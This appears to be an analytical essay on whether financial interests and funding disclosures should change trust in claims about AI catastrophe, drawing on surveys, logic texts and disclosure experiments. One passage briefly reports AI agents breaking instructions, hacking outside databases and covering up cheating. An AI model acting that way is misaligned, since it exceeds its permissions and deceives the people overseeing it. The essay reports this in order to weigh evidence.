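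The authors do not appear to have answered Casper and colleagues directly. The closest they came was in October 2024, before the criticism, when they added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues thank two of the authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussing the subject of the critical paper with them. When most of the group wrote on the same theme again in July 2025, they listed company roles in detail, including those of Li, Stoica and Liang.

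The omission clearly breached ordinary disclosure standards, but it is much less clear that the ties changed the argument. The article supports transparency requirements for advanced models and suggests a registry for them. It calls for an early warning system "as soon as possible" and predicts much more powerful and risky models in the near future. A lobbyist for Meta would probably have left those passages out. Twelve other people signed the article, and Casper and colleagues report no company ties for them. The twelve include Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics Politico had quoted a year earlier.

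Casper and colleagues could have said who, if anyone, paid for their work. They thank nine people in their acknowledgments but name no funder.

### Yann LeCun's employers and opinions

Yann LeCun is probably the most eminent scientist to dismiss catastrophic risk from AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies today's AI systems. He is a professor at New York University, and in 2013 he also joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up its AI research laboratory. He later became the company's chief AI scientist, and left at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works.

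LeCun's opinion of the danger has hardly changed. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans' desire to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in 2024 he dismissed them to *The Wall Street Journal* as "complete B.S." In November 2025, shortly before LeCun left Meta, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. When a US senator responded by calling for regulation, LeCun told him that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him, and called their studies dubious.

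LeCun's opposition to regulation suited Meta. The company released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, so any law that held developers responsible for what other people did with their models would have put it at serious legal risk. His main technical argument has long been that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. That suited Meta much less, and he kept saying it while the company was spending billions of dollars on these models. At the time, it was close to a claim against interest, which is a claim that appears to harm the person or organisation making it.

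Now the same argument helps him raise money. If language models are a dead end, investors should look for an alternative, and his company is developing one. But he held this view before he had a company to promote, so the belief probably led to the company. It is harder to know what he would think if he had never worked in industry, because he had been at Facebook for almost six years when he wrote the *Scientific American* article, and there is no good record of his opinions on the subject from before he had a commercial tie. A reader who distrusts him can still check his claims about what language models cannot do, since other people test those models constantly.

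### Build American AI and paid influencers

The AI industry also pays for persuasion that does not involve scientists. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Substack post *The Influence Machine* puts the super PAC's contributions and commitments at more than $140 million, about two-fifths of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

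In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video carrying Build American AI's message. She had received one of the offers herself. Viewers would not have known who was paying for the videos. According to a passage of her article reproduced in the newsletter Obsolete, an employee of the agency SM4 told her the goal was to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The agency wanted lifestyle influencers with left-leaning audiences, and one sample script ended with the speaker declaring support for "Team USA".

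The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, attacked the scheme in a press release titled *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The title names OpenAI as a funder, which goes further than the public evidence. The company's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, but OpenAI says that he and his wife acted privately and that the company has given neither organisation any money or other support.

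Obsolete doubts that the separation is real. It cites a report that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, although Lehane says he is not involved in its daily work. It also says Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI denied this too. The dispute matters more for judging OpenAI's honesty than the campaign's motive, because much of Brockman's own wealth depends on OpenAI.

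Obsolete also describes tactics aimed at people who warn about AI. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as each other's opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted violent images and predicted an apocalypse within a year. If the industry's allies ran both accounts, they were inventing an extremist to discredit real researchers.

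### What sceptics can say in reply

The influencer campaign was not research. Its messages concerned jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, and the reports mention no scientific findings. The campaign was about the danger of Chinese AI and did not claim that AI was safe. It is good evidence that people with money in AI will pay for hidden persuasion, but it gives no reason to distrust a computer scientist who has never dealt with them.

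Many sceptics fit that description, or come close to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Kapoor worked at Facebook before his doctorate, but that gives him little reason to protect the industry now, and the book largely attacks companies that exaggerate what their products can do. Industry money cannot explain why Gebru, one of the technology companies' best-known critics, also rejects the focus on extinction.

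The industry does not pay only for reassuring research. OpenAI contributes to The Alignment Project, and the laboratories' employees often publish alarming research about their models. A cynic can answer that this is compatible with lobbying against regulation, because a company might want the public to think its scientists have the problem under control. That is possible, but anyone who argues this must give up the simpler claim that companies suppress talk of danger.

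The evidence for this charge is strong on lobbying but weak on research. The lobbying evidence includes named donors, large sums and a price per video. For research, the careful measurements concern social media, and the closest example in AI is a policy article with missing affiliations and no experiments. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues identify a study that understated the risk of catastrophe because an AI company paid for it. One reason may be that sceptical research consists mostly of essays and arguments, which cost little and need no sponsor.

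Critics would do better to look at the safety assessments that laboratories publish with new models. These often conclude that a model is safe enough to release, and they influence what governments and customers believe about it. The people who write them usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests under the same conditions, because the company controls access to the versions it tested and to its internal records.

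## The view that evidence should be judged apart from its funder

Both charges are about the people who produce research on AI risk, and people with bad motives can still be right. Some writers conclude that readers should examine the evidence and ignore who paid for it. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who doubt predictions of AI catastrophe complain that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have drawn attention away from the risk itself. They would rather ask how a disaster could happen, step by step, and what each forecast assumes.

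There is a good case for judging evidence apart from its funder. Almost everyone who studies AI gets money from someone with a product or an opinion, so a reader who ignored all interested parties would have hardly anyone left to listen to. A critic can also allege a motive without opening the paper, and Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) found in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* that doing so may hurt a claim as much as attacking the data. Because critics can make this accusation as easily against a true finding as against a false one, it is a poor way to tell them apart.

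### Attacks on the source

Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) makes a typical attack on people who warn about AI. It suggests that talk of doom attracts investors to companies that have not yet found a way to make a profit. It then calls the danger "even less believable" in context, noting that Sam Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. Altman's interest in the sale is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it does not make the electricity grid any safer.

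This view also applies to sceptics of AI risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the case for AI catastrophe has no standard version that a critic could answer. They published this on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, but pointing out that they run an AI company does not supply the standard version they asked for.

Logic textbooks call both replies circumstantial ad hominem arguments. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarises the textbook definition as answering a claim by alleging that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind it. The broader genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from, whether or not anyone attacks a person. People commit it when they reject the fear of AI because it spread through internet forums, or reject a call for more evidence because tobacco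 companies used to make the same call.

The philosopher Douglas Walton used the terms a little differently. His book *Ad Hominem Arguments* has a separate category for allegations of bias, where complaints about funding belong. He kept "circumstantial" for cases where people's conduct contradicts their words. His example, in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), is a parent who smokes and tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. The child may fairly wonder whether she means it, but he would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless, because her smoking doesn't weaken her evidence about diseased lungs.

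Anthropic's Dario Amodei is in much the same position as the parent, since he warns about a technology that he is building. In such cases, Walton suggests that critics ask whether the person can explain the contradiction, whether the argument depends on the person's credibility, and whether they are concluding that the claim is false or only that the person's credibility is in doubt.

The parent can answer that nicotine is addictive. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All, Say People Trying To Sell* (2026) quotes Amodei's answer, which is that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. That answer suits Anthropic, and a critic may reasonably trust him less for giving it, but it would still be a fallacy to conclude from this that AI is safe.

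Hitchcock denies that there is any such fallacy. In practice his view is fairly close to Walton's, because Walton also thinks attacks on credibility are often reasonable, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness. The jury has to take the witness's word for what happened, so it matters whether she has a reason to lie.

### When a claim depends on trust

A mathematical proof is at the opposite extreme from testimony, because any competent mathematician can check each line, regardless of who paid the author. A test that other people can rerun depends almost as little on who funded it. If researchers publish their code and use a model that anyone can download, even a hostile laboratory can repeat the work and check the result.

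Forecasts of catastrophe are much more like testimony. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic (Salon mistakenly places him at OpenAI), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Nobody can rerun that forecast, or Yann LeCun's dismissal of such fears, as they could an experiment. Readers who lack the expertise to assess the reasons behind these opinions are partly relying on the men who hold them, so it is fair to ask what each has to gain.

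Outsiders can only partly check a lot of AI risk research. They cannot repeat the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI has described the same attack, and the two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal accept that the agents broke instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. They doubt that the agents acted "of their own volition". Redwood's funding is therefore a weak reason to doubt what the agents did, but a better reason to be cautious about what Redwood predicts from their behaviour.

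Even when a test can be repeated, readers have to take some things on trust. Researchers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, which leaves room for industrial selection. Most readers will also never rerun a test themselves, so they depend on someone else having tried.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming one. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record. Funding bears on interests and biases, so a novice can legitimately consider it. But Goldman's rule about bias is narrower than critics of AI research might want. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust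 the unbiased one more.

That seldom happens in arguments about AI, where many of the best-known people on both sides have something at stake. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what novices should do when every expert may be biased, and suggests that this is usually the case. Novices can still compare how much each expert has at stake, but they will also need Goldman's other kinds of evidence.

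Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the most useful evidence of credibility. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but people on both sides have records on nearer questions, such as what language models would soon be able to do, and a novice can check those. It is uncertain how much a good record on those questions tells us about someone's accuracy on extinction. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance. If he is right, forecasts from both sides deserve less weight even when nobody has paid for them.

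Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one expert's fees, because a novice cannot discover a shared bias by comparing the field's members with each other. He suggested that researchers competing for money might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. AI risk research has few large funders, so it is an obvious place to look for this. However, not all of the field's shared habits encourage alarm. *What just happened?*, an essay about the AI safety community, describes the community's long reluctance to criticise AI companies.

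Agreement between experts has a similar weakness, which Goldman showed with probabilities. Let H be the claim that some danger is real, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The strength of their combined testimony is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and X is three times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real than if it is not. X's testimony raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If Y is equally reliable and reached his opinion independently, his testimony raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. But if Y would have agreed with X whether or not the danger was real, his testimony adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 25 per cent.

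Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might be some evidence, since a person's careful choice of an expert is informative about that expert. Still, a senator whose three advisers share a funder should ask whether any of them would have noticed if the other two were wrong.

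### Scott Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against people who say that AI companies' warnings are a plot to advertise their products, distract the public from present harms or get regulators to shut out competitors. He replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

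Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). He says it covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, and that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey in October 2023, records 2,778 respondents. "Over half" is correct for only one version of the question. According to a passage from the study quoted by IFLScience, the share ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent depending on the wording. One version drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average well above the typical answer. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that question wording affects the answers.

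Researchers also chose whether to respond, and only 15 per cent of those with working email addresses did. Self-selection can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard a similar question, and their median answer before the talk was about 50 per cent. The wording and date differed too, but people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are plainly not a cross-section of AI researchers.

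The AI Impacts survey was probably much less skewed by who chose to reply. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply, a 40 per cent share of worried respondents would mean that about 20 per cent of the whole group were worried. He thought a difference that large was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. Even 20 per cent would be far too many people to dismiss as promoting AI companies.

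The survey figures Alexander gives do not compare outsiders with company staff, so they do not show that outsiders are "just as" worried. Many of the papers Bosten and Kleinberg checked had company authors, so one cannot assume that conference authors are outsiders either. Alexander's other examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and he says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only after he left Google in 2023. Both men are still good evidence in Goldman's sense, because they made their names building the technology long before they began campaigning about its dangers, which makes it hard to see them as followers repeating what a funder's circle believed.

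Alexander's argument is stronger when applied to the companies' leaders. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was debating the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI catastrophe. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. Both events predate the men's companies, so neither man can have invented the fear to sell his company's products.

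Money could still have affected who became influential. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligent AI inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it was achievable and immensely powerful. That belief gives someone reason both to be frightened and to start a company, so early believers would be common among founders even if most AI researchers disagreed with them. Grants could select researchers in the same way. A donor looking for people who share his fears will find some who have had them for years, so showing that a researcher's views came before the funding doesn't answer the complaint that the donor chose the researcher for those views.

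People can also keep a belief because they would lose too much by giving it up. In 2013 Amodei could have changed his mind about AI and lost little. Today Anthropic could probably survive if he decided that the danger was smaller than he had feared, but not if he decided that nobody should build such systems. He therefore has a stronger financial reason to keep believing that a careful company should keep building AI than to keep believing in the danger. The reverse is true for a researcher at a nonprofit devoted to AI risk, who could lose her next grant if she decided that the danger was small.

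The claim that a plot would be stupid is the weakest part of the argument, since companies sometimes choose stupid strategies. This one may not even have hurt Anthropic much, since its warnings did not scare off its investors. But the warnings have brought what The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls "a flurry of new action from states and cities", which a company hoping for light regulation would be unlikely to want.

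The Contrarian also argues that, although there are plenty of true believers, their view became the industry's standard one partly because it was expedient. This could be true without any plot, even if everyone involved has been sincere since 2013. Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger. But it does not show how much attention the danger would have received if nobody had profited from the attention, and it does little to answer the complaint about donors, because an expert with no company ties may still depend on a foundation.

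### Staff who gave up shares

Financial motives explain least about people who gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Wonkette says Coxon had worked there for only four months. If so, he was probably giving up shares he had not yet earned, but that is still a sacrifice, and it makes his warning close to a claim against interest.

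These departures are strong evidence of sincerity, but people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Coxon also brought little new evidence. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that such warnings had been public for years, notably in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and complains that journalists believed Coxon because he had helped make the technology.

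Hubinger backed Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, yet he kept his job and said the company was "trying its best". They seem to disagree more about whether a worried person should work there than about the size of the danger. Anyone who counts Coxon's resignation as evidence that AI is dangerous would also have to count Hubinger's staying as evidence that it is not, which Hubinger would reject.

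Alexander mentions dozens of other people who left, but counting departures can mislead, because employees who heard the same arguments and found them unconvincing had no reason to resign or tell a newspaper. Leaving can also bring rewards. Kokotajlo and Christiano both founded nonprofits, and someone who resigns in protest gains standing among people who already agree, though these rewards may well be worth less than the shares.

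### Sceptics whose views came before the money

The same survey supports the sceptics as much as it does Alexander. On the version with 1,321 answers, at least half the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or less, and most of them presumably had no more to gain from their answers than the worried respondents did. Low response rates are a problem for this figure too, because researchers who think the subject is silly may have been the least likely to complete the questionnaire.

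It is harder to show that LeCun's beliefs came before his financial interests than it is for Amodei or Altman, because of his long career at Facebook. The case is easier to make for the two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as long-standing sceptics of environmental claims that technology leads to catastrophe. They spent much of their careers on climate change and nuclear power, so their outlook is very unlikely to have come from AI companies. But a donor who likes that outlook could have selected them for it, just as a worried donor selects worried researchers. They would also find it awkward to say that AI is a real catastrophe after spending their careers arguing that people exaggerate catastrophes. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, which is a better reason to be cautious about their forecasts than their finances are.

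Sceptics have no equivalent of the resignations, because someone at an AI company who thinks its products are safe has no reason to leave in protest. The closest parallel would be a safety researcher who gave up a foundation salary after deciding that the danger was exaggerated, and that would get much less press coverage than Coxon's departure. A reader who counts public sacrifices will therefore find more among people who are worried, even if both sides are equally sincere.

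## How much disclosed funding lowers trust

In a Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans said they trust research findings less if they hear that an industry group paid for the work, while 32 per cent said it makes no difference and 10 per cent said it makes them trust the findings more. Fewer, 28 per cent, said they would trust findings less if the federal government paid for the work, while 48 per cent said it makes no difference and 23 per cent said they would trust the findings more.

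The survey counts the people who say they lose trust, but it doesn't measure how much they lose. Someone who would disregard the study gives the same answer as someone who would only read it more carefully. People may also misjudge their own behaviour. Besley and colleagues cite a 2010 review of research on financial ties in medicine, which found that people usually say they worry about such ties when asked directly. Yet people do not seem much less likely to enrol in a clinical trial when the researchers have a conflict of interest.

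Researchers can measure lost trust by disclosing a funding tie to some readers, hiding it from others, and comparing their opinions of the same work. They can express the difference as a trust reduction, the percentage by which a reader's trust in a finding falls when they learn of a conflict.

### Experiments on the public

Besley and colleagues ran two experiments in 2015 with Americans who did small online tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 526 people read about a proposed research partnership to study whether small amounts of trans fats in food damage health. The partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Each person read about one of the 15 possible combinations. In the second, 627 people read about a partnership on the health benefits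 of genetically modified grain, with the Food and Drug Administration as the government partner. Everyone then rated how fair the research would be from 1 to 7.

Adding Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the trans fat experiment and by 0.73 in the grain experiment. Adding the advocacy group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, less than half as much as Kellogg's lowered it. Adding Purdue raised the ratings slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance, and adding the government agencies made practically no difference.

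In the trans fat experiment, adding respectable partners to Kellogg's restored some of the lost trust, but not all of it. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 and all four partners together scored 4.56, while the lowest-rated partnership without Kellogg's scored 4.86. In the grain experiment, the four partners scored 4.80, about the same as the lowest-rated partnership without Kellogg's (4.77) but well below the highest (5.32). Only 26 to 50 people read about each combination, so small gaps between particular combinations mean little. Across the whole sample, Besley and colleagues saw no substantial sign that the loss depended on who the other partners were.

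Without Kellogg's, the average rating was about 5.2 in the trans fat experiment and 5.0 in the grain experiment, so the company's presence reduced trust by about 18 and 15 per cent respectively. But the lowest possible rating was 1, and counting from 1 makes the reductions about 22 and 18 per cent. Percentages from rating scales always depend on choices like this, so they are only roughly comparable.

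People who thought the research would be unfair were also less willing to use it. Besley and colleagues asked participants whether they would change their diet because of the results, whether they would share them, and whether the government should pay attention to them. Kellogg's involvement lowered these ratings by about 0.7 and 0.5 points, again out of 7. Lower fairness ratings statistically accounted for nearly all of that drop, though this kind of analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

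These numbers measure people's expectations, because the research had not been done and there were no findings to judge. They also cover only people who had noticed the partners, since Besley and colleagues excluded anyone who could not identify them afterwards. The loss might have been greater with another company, because the researchers chose Kellogg's after a pre-test in which students liked it better than similar food businesses.

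In a third experiment, 222 people commented on the trans fat partnership in their own words. When Kellogg's was involved, 69 per cent described it as a problematic partner, and one said it brought to mind "the tobacco industry and all that corruption". More than half also said something good about the partnership, so the company's involvement made people suspicious but didn't lead most of them to dismiss the research.

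Barnes and colleagues compared a conflict of interest with other reasons to doubt a claim. They gave 439 American students a list of short scientific claims, some with a criticism attached. One claim was that a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the questionnaire, students might read that his study had no control group, that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years, or that he had made up some of his data. They then rated their attitude to the claim on a six-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the US.

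The table shows the average fall in support for a claim, in points on the six-point scale. Cohen's *d*, in brackets, is the fall divided by the spread of people's answers. A *d* of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.

| Criticism | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
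| The scientist faked data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist faked data in earlier research | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |

Barnes and colleagues predicted that a flaw in the data would do more harm than a conflict of interest, but they found no statistically significant difference between the two. That means only that chance could explain the gap they saw, so it isn't enough to support their conclusion that the two have the same effect. They also corrected for having compared 15 pairs of criticisms, which makes real differences easier to miss.

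Among the adults, the conflict lowered support by 0.26 points more than the flaw did, making its effect nearly 50% larger. A rough calculation from the published averages, which treats each person's answers as unrelated, puts the true gap between zero and about 0.55 points. Among the students, the conflict could have lowered support by up to 0.15 points more than the flaw or up to 0.23 points less. To show that the effects are equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. It is safe to conclude that people gave a paid consultancy roughly the same weight as a serious flaw in the research, which is still remarkable because the flaw bears directly on whether the claim is true.

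The two criticisms of competence hardly mattered, but they were also weaker than the criticism about funding. "Many of his colleagues think he is sloppy" is gossip, while eight years of payments is a fact that someone could check. A more damning example of incompetence might have had more effect.

The claims were invented or obscure, so participants had no opinions to defend. That makes the comparison cleaner, but arguments about AI are different because many readers have already taken a side. The ratings do seem to be related to behaviour, since Barnes and colleagues found in earlier research that ratings of this kind matched people's choices between two prescription drugs. They also note that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedical researchers of conflicts of interest.

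### Doctors who marked down industry trials

Doctors should depend less on such cues than the public, because they have the training to judge a trial by its methods. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read summaries of three trials of fictional drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries named a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or named none.

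The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were most willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous trials. But they also trusted trials less when a drug company had paid for them, whether the methods were strong or weak. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one (odds ratio 0.52).

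"Half as willing" is a loose way to describe an odds ratio of 0.52. Suppose 60 in 100 doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.52 gives odds of 0.78, which means that about 44 in 100 would prescribe it after an industry-funded trial, a fall of about a quarter. If 90 in 100 would prescribe it after the NIH-funded trial, about 82 would after the industry-funded one.

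The odds ratio of 0.52 also combines a penalty for industry funding with a reward for NIH funding. Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) reports that doctors gave industry-funded trials less credit than trials with no stated funder, and that the gap was wider between industry-funded and NIH-funded trials. The comparison with no stated funder is therefore the better measure of how much naming a company lowers trust, and it gives a smaller loss than 0.52 suggests.

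Kesselheim and colleagues found their result worrying because they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour. The Incidental Economist noted the irony that three of the nine authors had themselves reported payments from drug companies or the industry's trade association, but did not consider the study less credible for it.

A more serious problem is that the doctors knew the trials were not real and that the researchers were studying the influence of funding disclosures, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study. A doctor who knows this may feel that ignoring the funder would look naive.

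Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, hid their purpose better and found a larger effect. They gave 50 people who worked with patients at an American hospital the same description of a study of "Serovux", an invented antidepressant for children. Twenty of the participants were physicians and most of the others were nurses. Half the group read about a professor who took no money from industry and wrote the paper with colleagues. The other half read that the manufacturer paid the professor about $100,000 a year and that an uncredited medical writer had produced the paper.

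Lacasse and Leo report a 31 per cent difference in credibility, which is 11 points as a share of the scale's 35-point maximum. The average score was 24.17 without the conflicts and 14.65 with them, or 39 per cent lower. None of the ten physicians who read about the conflicts would have recommended the drug for a child they cared about.

This drop in trust does not show how much industry funding usually matters. The professor had also put his name to a paper that someone else wrote, and readers might have distrusted him for that deception even if he had never taken any money. Lacasse and Leo acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the ghostwriting from that of the payments. They also told readers about the conflicts before describing the drug study, whereas journals usually put disclosures at the end. The experiment included only 50 people, all from one hospital, so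 even the size of the combined effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 7 to 15 points. Both authors disclose that they belong to Healthy Skepticism, a nonprofit that campaigns against misleading drug promotion.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Other experiments on doctors have found much smaller effects. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic, "vinquerine", and received 395 completed surveys. Each psychiatrist saw only one summary. In about half of the summaries, the second author was a consultant to a drug company and a line at the bottom said that the company had funded the trial. The invitation said only that the researchers wanted to know how psychiatrists evaluate scientific research.

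On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility 4.64 on average when the summary mentioned the company and 4.76 when it did not. Chance could easily explain the 0.12-point gap. The confidence interval, which is the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data, includes a loss of up to 0.47 points, or about 10 per cent. A loss as large as the one in Lacasse and Leo's experiment is therefore very unlikely for this kind of disclosure, though funding may still have had a smaller effect.

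When the researchers asked them afterwards, the psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results (an average of 8.0 out of 10) and mostly agreed that its funding makes results less valid (6.9). But they did not apply these beliefs to the summary they read. Psychiatrists with a low opinion of industry funding reacted to the disclosure no more than the others did.

The psychiatrists did find the trial less credible when its results were positive. They rated its credibility 4.29 when vinquerine beat an established drug and 5.10 when it did no better and had worse side effects. Tijdink and colleagues think the psychiatrists knew that journals publish too many positive results. If so, they were already allowing for one way sponsors distort the published evidence, whether or not the summary named a sponsor.

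A study using real trials found a similar but less clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took 75 published abstracts of industry-funded drug trials, removed identifying details, and showed one to each of 354 French general practitioners. Some versions gave no financial information, some named the company that paid for the trial, and some also listed the authors' ties to it. Average confidence in the conclusions, out of 10, was 3.6 with no financial information, 3.8 with the funder's name, and 3.2 with the funder's name and the authors' ties.

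None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was large enough to detect only big effects. The fall in trust from 3.6 to 3.2 is 11 per cent, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 1.3 points, which would be more than a third. The doctors' opinion of the treatment itself also fell, from 5.0 to 4.1, when they saw both the funder and the authors' ties, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues therefore say only that they found no evidence of a large effect. Confidence was low even without any disclosure, so the doctors may already have been suspicious, and many of them had more research experience than an ordinary GP.

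In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues tried the same thing with articles that teach doctors how to treat a condition. They gave 749 British doctors a review of either gout or indigestion, with one of four statements about the author's interests. The statements made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in either article. Fewer than one in ten of the invited doctors had volunteered, and the researchers could not tell whether readers thought the ties were unimportant or never looked at the statements.

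The largest of these studies, *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), used real submissions to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose peer reviewers do not normally see authors' conflict-of-interest forms. Over nearly four years, the researchers sent the forms to about half of the reviewers and withheld them from the rest. Their main analysis covered 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer from each group, so they could compare opinions of the same paper.

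Seeing the forms made no clear difference to reviewers' scores. When a paper's authors had reported a conflict, reviewers who saw the forms gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.85, the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure lowered trust. The confidence interval includes a fall of at most 0.05 points, while the journal's editors had earlier said that the smallest difference that might change their decision on a paper was about 0.4.

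Most of the reviewers (78 per cent) remembered seeing the information, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. They also said conflicts matter and they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked them what score they would have given in the other group, their answers nearly matched their real scores. Nobody had told them how much to subtract for a conflict, and the field has no agreed rule.

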